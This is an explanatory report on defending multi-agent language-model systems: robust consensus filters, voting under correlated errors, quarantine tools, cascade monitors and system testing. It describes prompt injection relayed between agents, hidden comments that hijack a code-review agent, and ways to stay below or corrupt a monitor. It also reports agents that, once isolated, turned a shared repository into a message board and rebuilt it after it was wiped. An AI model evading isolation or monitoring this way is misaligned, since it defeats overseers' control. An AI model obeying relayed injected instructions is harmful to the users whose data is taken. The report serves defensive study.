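With at most F hostile agents, the honest ones are certain to converge if and only if the network they form among themselves is (F + 1)-robust. This robustness ensures that, either among the honest agents with the highest values or among those with the lowest, some agent has at least F + 1 honest neighbours outside its group. It discards at most F of their values, so at least one remains and pulls it towards the others. Designers don't know in advance which agents will be hostile, but making the whole network (2F + 1)-robust is enough to guarantee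 convergence. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues, 2022) used proof-checking software to verify convergence conditions for this rule.

A full mesh of n agents has the highest possible robustness, with r equal to n/2 rounded up. The n − F honest agents also form a full mesh, so their robustness is (n − F)/2 rounded up, which must be at least F + 1. This requires n ≥ 3F + 1, the same limit as in the Byzantine generals problem.

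### What the filter costs

In a (2F + 1)-robust network, every agent has at least 2F + 1 neighbours, so it needs three links to withstand one hostile neighbour and seven to withstand three. A car in a platoon that follows only the vehicles directly ahead and behind has just two links, which is too few. Yuan and Ishii (2022) show in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* that agents need fewer links if they also pass on values from more distant members, though this brings back some of the relaying the rule was meant to avoid.

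Robustness is also hard to check, because a direct test has to compare every pair of non-overlapping groups. Eight agents form 3,025 such pairs, and 20 agents form about 1.7 billion. Designers can avoid the test by starting with a small r-robust network and linking each new agent to at least r existing ones, which keeps the network r-robust.

The filter also slows agreement and discards honest outliers. Suppose five honest agents in a full mesh start at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 100. Plain averaging brings them all to 29.2 in one step. With the filter set to F = 1, the gap between the highest and lowest values shrinks to a quarter at each step, from 90 to 22.5 and then 5.6, and the group settles at 12. If the reading of 100 came from the only sensor near a fire, the filter has discarded the most important reading.

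The protection fails if there are more than F hostile agents. With F = 1, an agent at 12 with neighbours at 10, 13, 100 and 100 discards only one of the two false values and moves to 41.7. If the hostile agents keep reporting 100, they eventually pull the whole group to that value.

### Can language-model agents agree on a number?

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language-model agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer any number, and each saw every proposal. A conventional program that always chose the lowest opening proposal would have succeeded every time. But even without a hostile member, the agents reached a valid agreement in only 41.6 percent of 600 runs. The rate fell from 46.6 percent in groups of four to 33.3 percent in groups of 16.

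Adding hostile agents lowered the success rate further, mostly because the groups ran out of time. They rarely settled on a wrong result. Warning agents that some members might be hostile also lowered the better model's success rate, from 75.4 to 59.1 percent, when no members were hostile. Warnings worked much better against self-copying instructions, where the agent had a specific kind of request to refuse. The agreement experiment used two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, so stronger ones may do better.

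Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, had ordinary software remove the highest and lowest proposals before the model read them. The 15 honest agents ran on a small Llama model, and hostile agents pushed towards the two ends of the range. Each figure in the table is based on ten trials with a filter that removed six values from each end.

| Hostile agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
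|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter worked even when it removed more values than there were hostile agents, which is useful because a defender seldom knows the exact number. With six hostile agents and no filter, the group failed in every trial, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The filter added little in a network with fewer links, where the agents already agreed most of the time.

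These hostile agents were easy to filter out because they proposed extreme values and had no information about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who proposed values within the honest agents' range could evade it. The filter also kept working when more than a third of the agents were hostile. This is consistent with the theory, which implies only that some attack can succeed beyond that limit.

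### What changes when agents exchange arguments

Software can discard the highest and lowest of five numbers, but there is no obvious way to do this with five written arguments. Disagreement is also a much weaker sign that something is wrong, because honest agents may answer the same question differently, whereas Lamport and colleagues assumed that working computers with the same input produce the same output. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that the number of hostile agents may also change during a task as an infection spreads. The classical rules assume a fixed limit on that number.

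An argument can also change an agent's answer completely, while averaging usually moves it only part of the way. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents changed their answers after reading those of other agents. On a general-knowledge test, a small Llama model changed 64 of 100 answers, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 79 percent. DeepSeek-R1 changed only one answer. The other agents' answers helped the Llama model, but an agent that changes its answers so readily may be just as easy for a hostile agent to mislead.

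A majority may be temporary. In one of Ruan and colleagues' examples, two of three agents first answer 17 and one answers 13, but after they exchange reasoning, two answer 13. Their system therefore waits until enough agents have kept the same answer for a set number of rounds, then stops any agents still working. It was 1.2 to 20 times as fast as existing methods, with accuracy within 2.5 percent of theirs. However, it is designed to handle agents that stop responding, not agents that lie.

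*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a protocol that converts each written proposal into a fixed form with a verdict, a confidence level and references to evidence. A decision needs signatures from 2f + 1 agents in a group of 3f + 1, where at most f are hostile. Any two sets of 2f + 1 signers share at least f + 1 agents, so at least one shared agent is honest. Two contradictory decisions can therefore both pass only if an honest agent signs both. The signatures prove that enough agents accepted a decision, but not that it is correct.

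### Who should judge the answers?

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave more weight to confident agents. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. They reported that a fully connected group of seven answered every question correctly when six of its members were faulty, far beyond the one-third limit, with confidence measured from the model's internal activity. When agents reported their own confidence instead, the group was right on 90 percent of mathematics problems but only 30 percent of safety questions.

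The faulty agents in this test were weaker models making honest mistakes, not attackers. The test also used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models usually got them right and weak ones did not. Under those conditions, confidence was a good guide to which agent to believe.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the version with self-reported confidence against hostile agents that always claimed complete certainty. They compared it with their own method, in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. The agent discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, lowest first, and then revises its answer using the rest. The table shows results for fully connected groups of seven agents. In the HMMT test, three agents were hostile. In the other tests, one was hostile and two were weak but honest.

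| Test | Strong agents before discussion | Group answer, self-reported confidence | Group answer, neighbours' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT-25 (mathematics) | 100% | 10% | 93% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 74% | 0% | 77% |
| MATH-500 | 68% | 47% | 74% |
| Five common-sense tests | 53% | 38% | 56% |

Scoring by neighbours prevented the collapse, but the group did only slightly better than its strong members had done alone, and on HMMT it did worse. The four honest agents in the HMMT test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and all started with the right answer every time, so a majority vote before any discussion would always have been right. That vote would have taken seven model calls, whereas Lee and colleagues' method made 91 over six rounds. Their method also depends on agents recognising a good answer, and an overconfident agent may reject its neighbours' correct ones.

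In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) assign the scoring to separate evaluators and combine the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. When each evaluator gives a single score, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators score an answer 80, 85 and 90 and two hostile ones score it 0, the median is 80, while the average is 51.

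The system chose the right answer to 71 of 100 questions. Jo and Park estimated that systems in which agents vote on one leader's proposal would get 64 or 50 right, depending on how many votes the proposal needs. These estimates assume a mediocre proposal, so the system's advantage could be smaller in practice. A decision took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were hostile, whereas a leader-based system has to start again each time the leader turns out to be hostile. In a test on one question, eight honest evaluators withstood six hostile ones but not seven.

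### Trust based on past answers

A group can also give more weight to agents that have been right before. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), the system's owner first tests each agent on questions with known answers and sets the agent's trust score to the square of its accuracy. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.64, and one that is right half the time scores 0.25. Later, the owner checks a random 20 percent of questions and updates the scores, in case an agent that behaved well during the test has changed.

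An agent that starts lying on every question has an 11 percent chance of avoiding a check on the first ten, but an agent that lies only once, on the question that matters most, has an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. Checking also requires the owner to know the right answers, which is difficult for open-ended work. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) instead raises or lowers each agent's score according to how much it contributed to answers that earned a reward, but this still requires a way to judge the final answer.

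### When agents built on one model err together

Votes are worth less when the voters make the same mistakes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that N agents are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two agents' votes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together.

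| Correlation | 5 agents | 15 agents | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Voting can still work if the agents that are wrong give different answers. If 40 percent of agents find the right answer and the rest are scattered over ten wrong ones, the right answer wins. It loses if most of the rest choose the same wrong answer, as models often did in the test on Colombian law.

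Suppose five of nine agents are copies of one model and the other four each run a different model. If the copies share a mistake, they outvote the others even when all four are right. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, proposes voting within each family of related models, then between families. The five copies would then have one vote out of five. This method helps only if the families differ in size and each is usually right. An attacker might get around it by disguising which model an agent runs on.

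Under the one-third limit, a group of ten agents can tolerate three hostile ones. If four of the ten run on the same model, a common-cause failure can give an attacker control of all four, which exceeds the limit. The group can withstand the compromise of any one model if no more than three agents run on each. It can withstand the compromise of any two if no more than three agents in total run on the two most widely used models.

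Scoring methods have a related weakness because the judges are also language models. Kim and colleagues warn that correlated errors make models less reliable judges of one another's work. An agent that shares a misconception with its neighbours may score their wrong answer highly and discard a correct one from a less similar model.

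## Damping, isolating and detecting a cascade

Voting and filtering can outweigh a hostile minority only while it stays small. Other defences try to keep the minority small by weakening what passes between agents, cutting off agents already affected, or raising an alarm in time for someone to act.

### Ways to keep a disturbance local

A network of ten language-model agents that all read one another's messages has a spectral radius of 9. Suppose that in each round, an agent adopts a false claim from any one neighbour with probability β = 0.05 and drops it with probability δ = 0.3. The claim spreads because β times the spectral radius is 0.45, which is more than δ. The table compares four ways to make the claim die out.

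| Change | Claim's reach per round | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 1.15 at first | none |
| Lower gain: β falls to 0.03 | × 0.97 | agents also accept fewer true claims |
| Fewer links: each agent exchanges messages with five others | × 0.95 | 20 of 45 links |
| Slower links: messages only every other round | × 0.90 on average | news takes about twice as long |
| Compartments: two groups of five joined by one link | × 0.91 | 24 of 45 links |

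Slower links help here because agents continue to drop the claim between exchanges. In a control loop, slower links can do harm because older measurements may make a stable controller unstable.

Spare capacity limits overload but does nothing against false claims. If ten agents share their work equally and one fails, the other nine can cover for it if each has 11 percent spare capacity. If the ten are split into two separate groups of five, each agent needs 25 percent, because only four agents can take over the failed agent's work. Compartments therefore help contain false claims, but they increase the spare capacity needed to absorb overload.

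A safe fallback lets an agent that loses a neighbour continue in a reduced but harmless way, for example by using the last reliable value or refusing risky actions. The fallback should not depend on something every agent will need at the same time. Waymo's cars had a fallback for dark traffic lights, but the cars all partly relied on the same remote staff for it.

### Two groups of five

The spectral radius of the divided network follows from its symmetry. Let a be the weight of each of the two agents that form the bridge, and b the weight of each of the other eight. A bridge agent has links to the other bridge agent and to four ordinary ones, while an ordinary agent has links to one bridge agent and three ordinary ones. The spectral radius ρ therefore satisfies

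ρa = a + 4b and ρb = a + 3b

Eliminating a and b gives ρ² − 4ρ − 1 = 0, so ρ = 2 + √5, or about 4.24. With β at 0.05, βρ is about 0.21, which is below 0.3, so the claim dies out.

The agents lose much of their ability to work together. Only one of the 25 direct links between the two groups remains, so a discovery by an ordinary agent in one group takes three handoffs to reach an ordinary agent in the other. If each handoff preserves a useful fact 90 percent of the time, 73 percent of such facts arrive. Comparing answers also becomes less reliable. If each agent is right 65 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of ten agents is right 83 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a vote of five.

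With δ at 0.3, dividing the team changes the outcome only if β is between 0.033 and 0.071. Below that range the claim dies out anyway, and above it the claim grows even in the divided network. Xie and colleagues fitted a much higher β and a much lower δ to teams without a defence, so two agents exchanging messages would be enough to keep a claim going. In such a team, the bridge would only delay the claim's arrival in the second group. But an operator who notices in time can separate the two groups by cutting one link, whereas splitting the network in which every agent has five links would take at least five cuts.

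A survey of medical agents, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), cites tests that also support separation. Teams that put everything into one shared pool were the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralised teams absorbed local errors before they spread.

Compartments fail if the agents share a resource that the designer overlooked. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all had legitimate access to the same software repository and used it as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

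### Limits on what one agent may ask of another

Even agents that have to communicate do not have to obey every request. An agent that reads a hostile instruction can pass it on as an ordinary task, and the next agent carries it out because it trusts the sender. Each agent may be doing exactly what its designers intended, so nothing looks like an attack. News reports described this problem in October 2026. According to Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026), investigators had found it over five months at JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate and French government bodies.

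The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated the attacks. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, a Russian news report, points out that the receiving system might have refused the same request from an outsider. The most serious flaw, in a Google tool that connects agents to databases, scored 8 out of 10 for severity, and one at Rapid7 scored 2.7. Both companies have fixed their flaws. Google's fix restricts which network addresses the tool can contact. This blocks that route but does not change which agents trust each other. Neither report describes an actual theft. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers the attacks a form of prompt injection rather than something new.

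Agent protocols are sets of rules for communication, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. *Protocol Pivoting* (Mohiuddin, 2026) argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone, so an attacker can exploit the trust between protocols. Mohiuddin calls these attacks protocol pivoting. Draft guidance in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) warns that an agent that receives a delegated task inherits the sender's trust, and tells tool providers to treat everything in a request as untrusted. Stricter rules also take time to reach existing systems. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) cautions that older servers may lag behind these changes.

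Improving the receiving model's judgement may not be enough to stop a cascade. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a harmful command when another agent requested it. Those models are now old, but the result explains why many designers put the limits in ordinary software outside the model.

Security engineers call the underlying weakness the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad authority misuses it on behalf of someone who has less. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes restricting an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain of delegation. Suppose a user may open files A and B, the first agent may open B and C, and the second agent may open B and D. The second agent could then open only B when acting for this user.

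Other designs let permissions shrink but never grow as they pass from agent to agent. In *CAPMAS* (2026), an agent can narrow a permission before passing it on, without contacting a central server. Without this narrowing, an agent that manages projects might also inherit access to personnel records. *AgentCap* (2026) adds rules on which types of agent may delegate to which, and how long the chain may be. It checks every link of the chain each time, so withdrawing one permission also disables every permission derived from it.

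In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) simulated 2,000 cases to measure how much such limits reduce the damage one hijacked agent can do. The environment had 8,100 possible actions. An agent that inherited its sender's full permissions could perform all of them, while one with narrowed permissions could perform 1.5 on average. Each check took less than three millionths of a second. Both researchers work for a company that sells such controls, and the 1.5 is simply the average size of the tasks they delegated. Their more informative finding is that three widely used frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, had no such limits by default.

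Someone has to decide which permissions each task needs. If they are too narrow, the agent fails or keeps asking for more, and if they are too broad, harmless-looking steps can add up to a theft. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes a demonstration in which hidden text made a code-reviewing agent copy a confidential page from another project to a place where the attacker could read it. The agent had permission for every step. Limiting its permissions to the project under review would have stopped this attack, but not an attack that needed only that project's files.

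### Isolating agents after an alarm

Permission limits cannot retract faulty information that other agents have already read. Zhan and colleagues therefore built Airlock, a program that records which agent read what. After an alarm, Airlock traces where the faulty information has gone and blocks the actions that depend on it.

They tested it on a smart-home service. An assistant answered questions and controlled a lamp using a schedule with one corrupted entry, while a separate program controlled other devices without reading the schedule. The table shows what happened when the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

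| Response | Faulty lamp commands | Answers affected by the bad entry | Commands from the separate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, selective cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the source came too late because the assistant had already read the schedule. The selective cut withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, so users still received answers, but nearly all of them were affected. Full quarantine did no better in this case than stopping the whole team. When the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the source was both the simplest response and the best. It prevented every faulty command and left all 45 answers correct, compared with nine under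 either version of Airlock.

In the wider tests, Airlock preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other methods that stopped every harmful action. Its commands take time to arrive, so it first holds everything that might be affected and later releases what turns out to be safe. At the busiest site, up to 1 percent of commands took more than about 2.3 seconds, while the next faulty lamp command typically came 7.6 seconds after the alarm. Airlock assumes that the alarm is correct and that the attacker does not try to evade it.

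### How CASPIAN detects a cascade

CASPIAN, the monitoring program by Venkatesh and colleagues, could supply such an alarm. It works in five steps:

1. It records four channels: messages, shared memory, the use of tools, and running behaviour such as delays, errors and the number of tokens used.
2. For each pair of agents and each channel, it predicts the second agent's behaviour from that agent's own past. It then measures how much of the remaining, unexplained behaviour the first agent's activity accounts for.
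3. It combines these measurements into a matrix and calculates the two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence.
4. It goes on watch when λ₁, the sum λ₁ + λ₂ and the ratio λ₂/λ₁ all rise. Influence is then growing, and the two patterns are becoming similar in strength.
5. It raises an alarm at once if the pattern has changed abruptly or influence has spread across several channels, provided there is also a strong path between agents. Otherwise, it waits to see whether the warning signs persist.

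If λ₁ rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and λ₂ from 0.2 to 0.5, their sum grows from 1.0 to 1.5 and the ratio λ₂/λ₁ from 0.25 to 0.5, so the program goes on watch. It waits 1/(1 − λ₂/λ₁) turns, rounded up, which is two turns here. The warning signs must be present in at least half of those turns.

In its second step, CASPIAN treats one agent's activity as a cause of another's if it helps predict what the other agent does next. This could wrongly identify a cause when two agents react to the same file at different speeds, although accounting for each agent's past removes some of these errors.

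Two of the checks in the fifth step can never fail if the published formulas are taken literally. The test for an abrupt change compares the relative rise in the ratio with its absolute rise, and the relative rise is always larger because the ratio starts below 1. The test for a strong path accepts any path whose weakest link is at least as strong as a weighted average of all the links, so a path consisting of only the strongest link always passes. The software presumably uses stricter versions, since leaving out either test changed the results.

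### Detection, blame and false alarms

Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 2,908 recorded runs, about a quarter of them harmless. When set to flag 5 percent of harmless runs, it detected 79 percent of attacks. Its live alarm caught 74 percent within five turns. The 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to a score calculated over the whole run, so it may not hold for the live alarm.

If attacks are rare, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent can make most alarms false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are attacks. The program would detect 79 of them and also flag 495 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in seven would indicate a real attack.

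Once an attack had succeeded, CASPIAN identified the agent where it began in 73 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark and framework. It also tries to identify the agent that relayed the harmful influence and the one that amplified it most, but it got all three right in only 33 to 51 percent of cases. Automatically isolating the agents it identifies would therefore often cut off a healthy one. CASPIAN took an average of 1.5 to 2.7 turns to confirm a cascade after it began.

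The table compares CASPIAN with other methods on teams built with AutoGen, at the same 5 percent setting.

| Method | What it examines | Attacks detected | Detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | individual messages | 28% | 20% |
| PromptArmor | individual messages | 36% | 25% |
| Language-model judge | last ten turns | 61% | 44% |
| Language-model judge | whole run, afterwards | 71% | not applicable |
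| BlindGuard | pattern of messages between agents | 65% | 52% |
| CASPIAN | four channels | 87% | 79% |

Message filters did badly because each message in a cascade can look harmless. When CASPIAN monitored only messages, without its extra channels, its overall detection rate fell from 79 to 61 percent. Its lead over other methods is less certain for teams that debate, because its detection rate there is 84 percent in the comparison with those methods but 72 to 76 percent in the detailed results.

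A filter can still block a message before any agent reads it, whereas CASPIAN has to wait until influence has begun to spread. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes two related defences: labels that mark messages as coming from another agent, and inspector agents that look for malicious content. Filters may be needed at several points. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* reports that some attacks on a research assistant weakened as text passed through later steps, while others persisted. The automated judge in that study agreed with people on only 76.8 percent of sampled outputs, so its verdicts are a weak basis for automatic shutdowns.

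### How a circuit breaker works

A software circuit breaker normally lets requests through and counts failures. When failures reach a limit, it blocks all requests for a set time, then lets a few through as a test. It returns to normal if these succeed and blocks requests again if they fail.

The designer has to choose the limit, the waiting time and what to block. A low limit stops a cascade early but also reacts to ordinary faults. A short wait restores service quickly but may put new load on a system before it has recovered. Blocking one action disrupts less than blocking a whole agent, but leaves the agent free to cause harm in other ways.

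### When the defence becomes the target

An attacker can deliberately trip a circuit breaker. Suppose the breaker blocks a tool for 60 seconds if at least half of the requests in a ten-second window fail. If genuine users make four successful requests in that window, the attacker needs only four failing ones. Repeating these whenever the tool returns can keep it blocked for 60 of every 70 seconds. Other protections have similar weaknesses. Fear of a market halt can speed up selling, and repeated attacks on a grid can use up the load it has available to shed.

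If each user had a separate circuit breaker, an attacker's failed requests would block only the attacker. This works less well if the attacker has many accounts, or if all requests arrive through one shared agent.

Attackers can abuse isolation in the same way. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock assumes it used everything it received. An attacker could therefore expose every agent to an item that is sure to raise an alarm, and the quarantine might then stop the whole team. Even partial isolation can cause overload. Ten agents with 25 percent spare capacity can lose two, but isolating a third overloads the remaining seven. An operator could let software isolate up to two agents and require a person to approve any more, though a real infection could spread while the person decides.

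An attacker may corrupt a defence or stay below its threshold instead of provoking it. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* includes an attack called verifier corruption, which biases the outside checker towards accepting unsupported claims. An attacker can stay below a threshold without access to the checker. Suppose a loop has a gain of 0.9 and an alarm that reacts only to readings wrong by more than 5. An attacker who falsifies every reading by 4 never triggers the alarm, yet the deviation builds up towards 40.

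Adding up small errors over time makes this harder. If the monitor subtracts an allowance of 1 from each error and raises an alarm when the running total exceeds 12, it reacts to the fifth false reading, when the deviation is about 16. The attacker can still avoid detection by keeping each error at 1 or less, but the deviation then cannot exceed 10. A smaller allowance would restrict the attacker further, but ordinary measurement errors would cause more false alarms. CASPIAN's tests did not include attackers who adapt to the monitoring, so it is unclear how much such attackers could do undetected.

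Limiting a suspect agent's permissions gradually makes false alarms less disruptive and so less useful to an attacker. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority delegated to an agent from the part it can use at a given moment. An operator can reduce what the agent can currently use without cancelling the delegation, for example by letting it read files but not change them. The agent quickly gets its full permissions back if the alarm was false, but the attacker keeps some access for longer if it was real.

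Requiring two independent signals before a drastic step also reduces false alarms. If two detectors each catch 79 percent of attacks and flag 5 percent of harmless runs, and their errors are unrelated, both will flag 62 of the 100 attacks in the earlier example and about 25 of the 9,900 harmless runs. About 70 percent of the joint alarms would then be real, instead of 14 percent with one detector. But the pair would miss 38 attacks instead of 21, and an attacker would need to evade only one detector to prevent a joint alarm. To limit this problem, an operator can let either signal trigger a mild, reversible restriction and reserve full isolation for when both agree. Two detectors that run on the same model or read the same logs may make the same errors, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

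## Testing whole systems and deciding who is responsible

Alarms and quarantines act only after a cascade has begun. Operators can test for possible cascades before deployment, but tests of single agents rarely reveal them. Suppose one agent manages a damaged power grid while another writes public announcements. The grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of danger but not yet able to carry a full load. The other agent takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. Each agent used the word correctly for its own job and would have passed its own test.

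Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues give this invented example in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute. They recommend testing the agents together over many rounds.

### Does the interaction cause the failure?

When a team of agents fails, the cause may be a single agent or the interaction between agents. To distinguish the two, *SoK* (2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security (not the jailbreak review with the same main title), recommends repeating a test with the link between the agents removed. Suppose an attack causes harm in 30 percent of runs with the link. If the rate is still 30 percent without it, the weakness lies in a single agent. If the rate falls to 10 percent, the interaction amplifies the weakness, and if it falls to zero, the interaction creates it.

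The comparison works only if nothing else changes, but changing the topology often also changes what the agents remember and which tools they can access. It also cannot detect collusion, because agents that cannot affect each other cannot collude. The survey includes an audit of 44 works on evaluation and still lists isolating the effect of interaction as an open problem.

### Simulation

In a simulation, the real agents act in a virtual environment. Testers can add agents until the group's behaviour changes abruptly, or reword the instructions slightly to see whether the outcome changes. The agents need the same models, instructions and tools as in deployment, since changing any of these in effect creates a different agent.

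Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate by a safety factor to allow for a simulation's lack of realism. If 2 percent of runs fail and the factor is 5, the operator should plan for 10 percent. The factor is a matter of judgement, and it doesn't help if no run fails, because any multiple of zero is zero. A failure that occurs in 1 percent of runs has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 100 runs. Even after 300 runs without a failure, the true rate in the simulation could be about 1 percent, so it would be safer to apply the factor to that rate.

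### Deliberate faults and attack exercises

Testers can find rare failures faster by deliberately injecting faults. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a later framework for the Australian government, lists faults to inject, such as missing agents, late replies, corrupted results and tools that contradict each other. Testers then measure whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

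The result of a test applies only to similar conditions. The database that Huang, Magnusson and colleagues tested recovered under a light load but not under a heavier one, so a test at a quiet hour would have missed the problem. Testing with random faults is also better for assessing the risk from accidents than from attacks. In the model of the Polish grid, harmful pairs of failures were so rare that 1,000 random tests would have had a 47 percent chance of finding none.

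The people who supervise the agents need testing too. Testers can add known errors to the requests that staff review and count how many the staff catch at their normal working pace. A similar exercise with a surge of requests might have shown Waymo that its remote staff would fall behind.

In red teaming exercises, testers attack the system to find the most harmful combination, for example by replacing one agent with a hostile one. A successful attack proves that the tested configuration has a weakness, but finding none proves little because the search may have missed some. For example, a better search later found attacks on a drone algorithm that SwarmFuzz had missed. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Huang, 2025) proposes standard stress tests that examine how far a malicious instruction spreads between agents and how much its effects grow. Standard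 tests would make designs easier to compare, though developers might then prepare only for the attacks in the tests.

### Staged trials

The 2025 guide recommends moving from simulation to an isolated copy of the real system, then to a small pilot, and finally to full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the stage before, the operator should find out why before continuing.

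A pilot is more realistic than a simulation, but its results can still be misleading. Staff usually watch a pilot more closely than they will watch the full system, so they may correct coordination failures that would later go unnoticed. A pilot is also smaller than the full system, so it can miss failures that appear only at scale. For example, a pilot with three of the identical controllers described earlier would have passed, but adding a fourth makes the system unstable.

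### Frameworks for finding risks

Testers also need to know which failures to look for. The 2025 guide describes six failures in systems that one organisation controls and gives an invented example of each.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent misreads sales of 10,500 units as 105,000, and others order materials and lorries to match |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Two agents understand "stable" differently |
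| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud checkers built on one model miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | A planning group adopts the first agent's favourite idea and drops better ones |
| Deficient theory of mind | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices and ends the surge |
| Mixed motive dynamics | One agent splits an order into $9,999 parts to avoid another agent's $10,000 approval limit |

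The guide leaves out attackers, but an attacker could trigger several of these failures, for example by supplying the wrong sales figure. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2026), from the software security foundation OWASP, covers attacks. It has a category for cascading failures, which concerns how a fault spreads and grows across agents, and separate categories for common starting points, such as poisoned memory. A security team can therefore use the list to check both how an attack might begin and what would limit the damage.

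Darius and colleagues, at Germany's Fraunhofer institute for communication systems, focus on harm to society. They developed Agentology, a language with two types of diagram for showing how interacting AI systems behave. Their hypothetical scenarios include trading agents that make electricity prices volatile by acting alike, and welfare agents whose interactions end up scoring citizens without anyone having planned it. A shared diagram can reveal a feedback loop that no team noticed because each knew only its own part. But someone still has to measure the loop's gain and delay to determine whether it is dangerous.

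### How much existing security guidance covers

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 security frameworks against 193 threats. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means indirect guidance and 3 means a specific countermeasure. A threat counts as covered if it scores at least 2. The table shows the four frameworks with the widest coverage.

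| Framework | Threats covered | Threats with a specific countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's guidance for agents | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

Even OWASP's guidance offers specific countermeasures for only 28 of the 193 threats. It covers another 98 indirectly and offers minimal guidance on the remaining 67. The narrowest framework covers 6.2 percent of the threats. Five threats received the lowest score under all 16 frameworks.

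Non-determinism, the tendency of an agent to act differently under identical conditions, scored lowest of the nine categories. Its average was 1.23, so the frameworks offered even indirect guidance in at most 23 percent of cases. This gap matters for testing because one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. Data leakage averaged 1.34 and the abuse of trust between agents 1.37. Memory poisoning scored highest, at 1.58.

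These figures are only a rough guide. Generative AI produced the original list of about 1,700 possible threats, and one certified professional did the first review. Many of the threats are hypothetical. Non-determinism has 34 entries and injection has only seven, so non-determinism counts almost five times as much in the totals. Cascades have no category of their own. The scores measure what the documents cover, not whether organisations that follow them have fewer failures.

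### When the agents belong to different organisations

The 2026 framework distinguishes three arrangements according to the rules that all the interacting agents share.

| Arrangement | Who can see the whole | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | that organisation | that organisation |
| Several organisations share a platform and rules | the platform, if members share their data | the platform, while each member controls only its own agents |
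| Agents meet on the open internet | nobody | nobody alone |

A company may be wrong about which arrangement it is in. If it builds a service for human customers and some of them send agents instead, its system includes agents that it doesn't control and hasn't tested.

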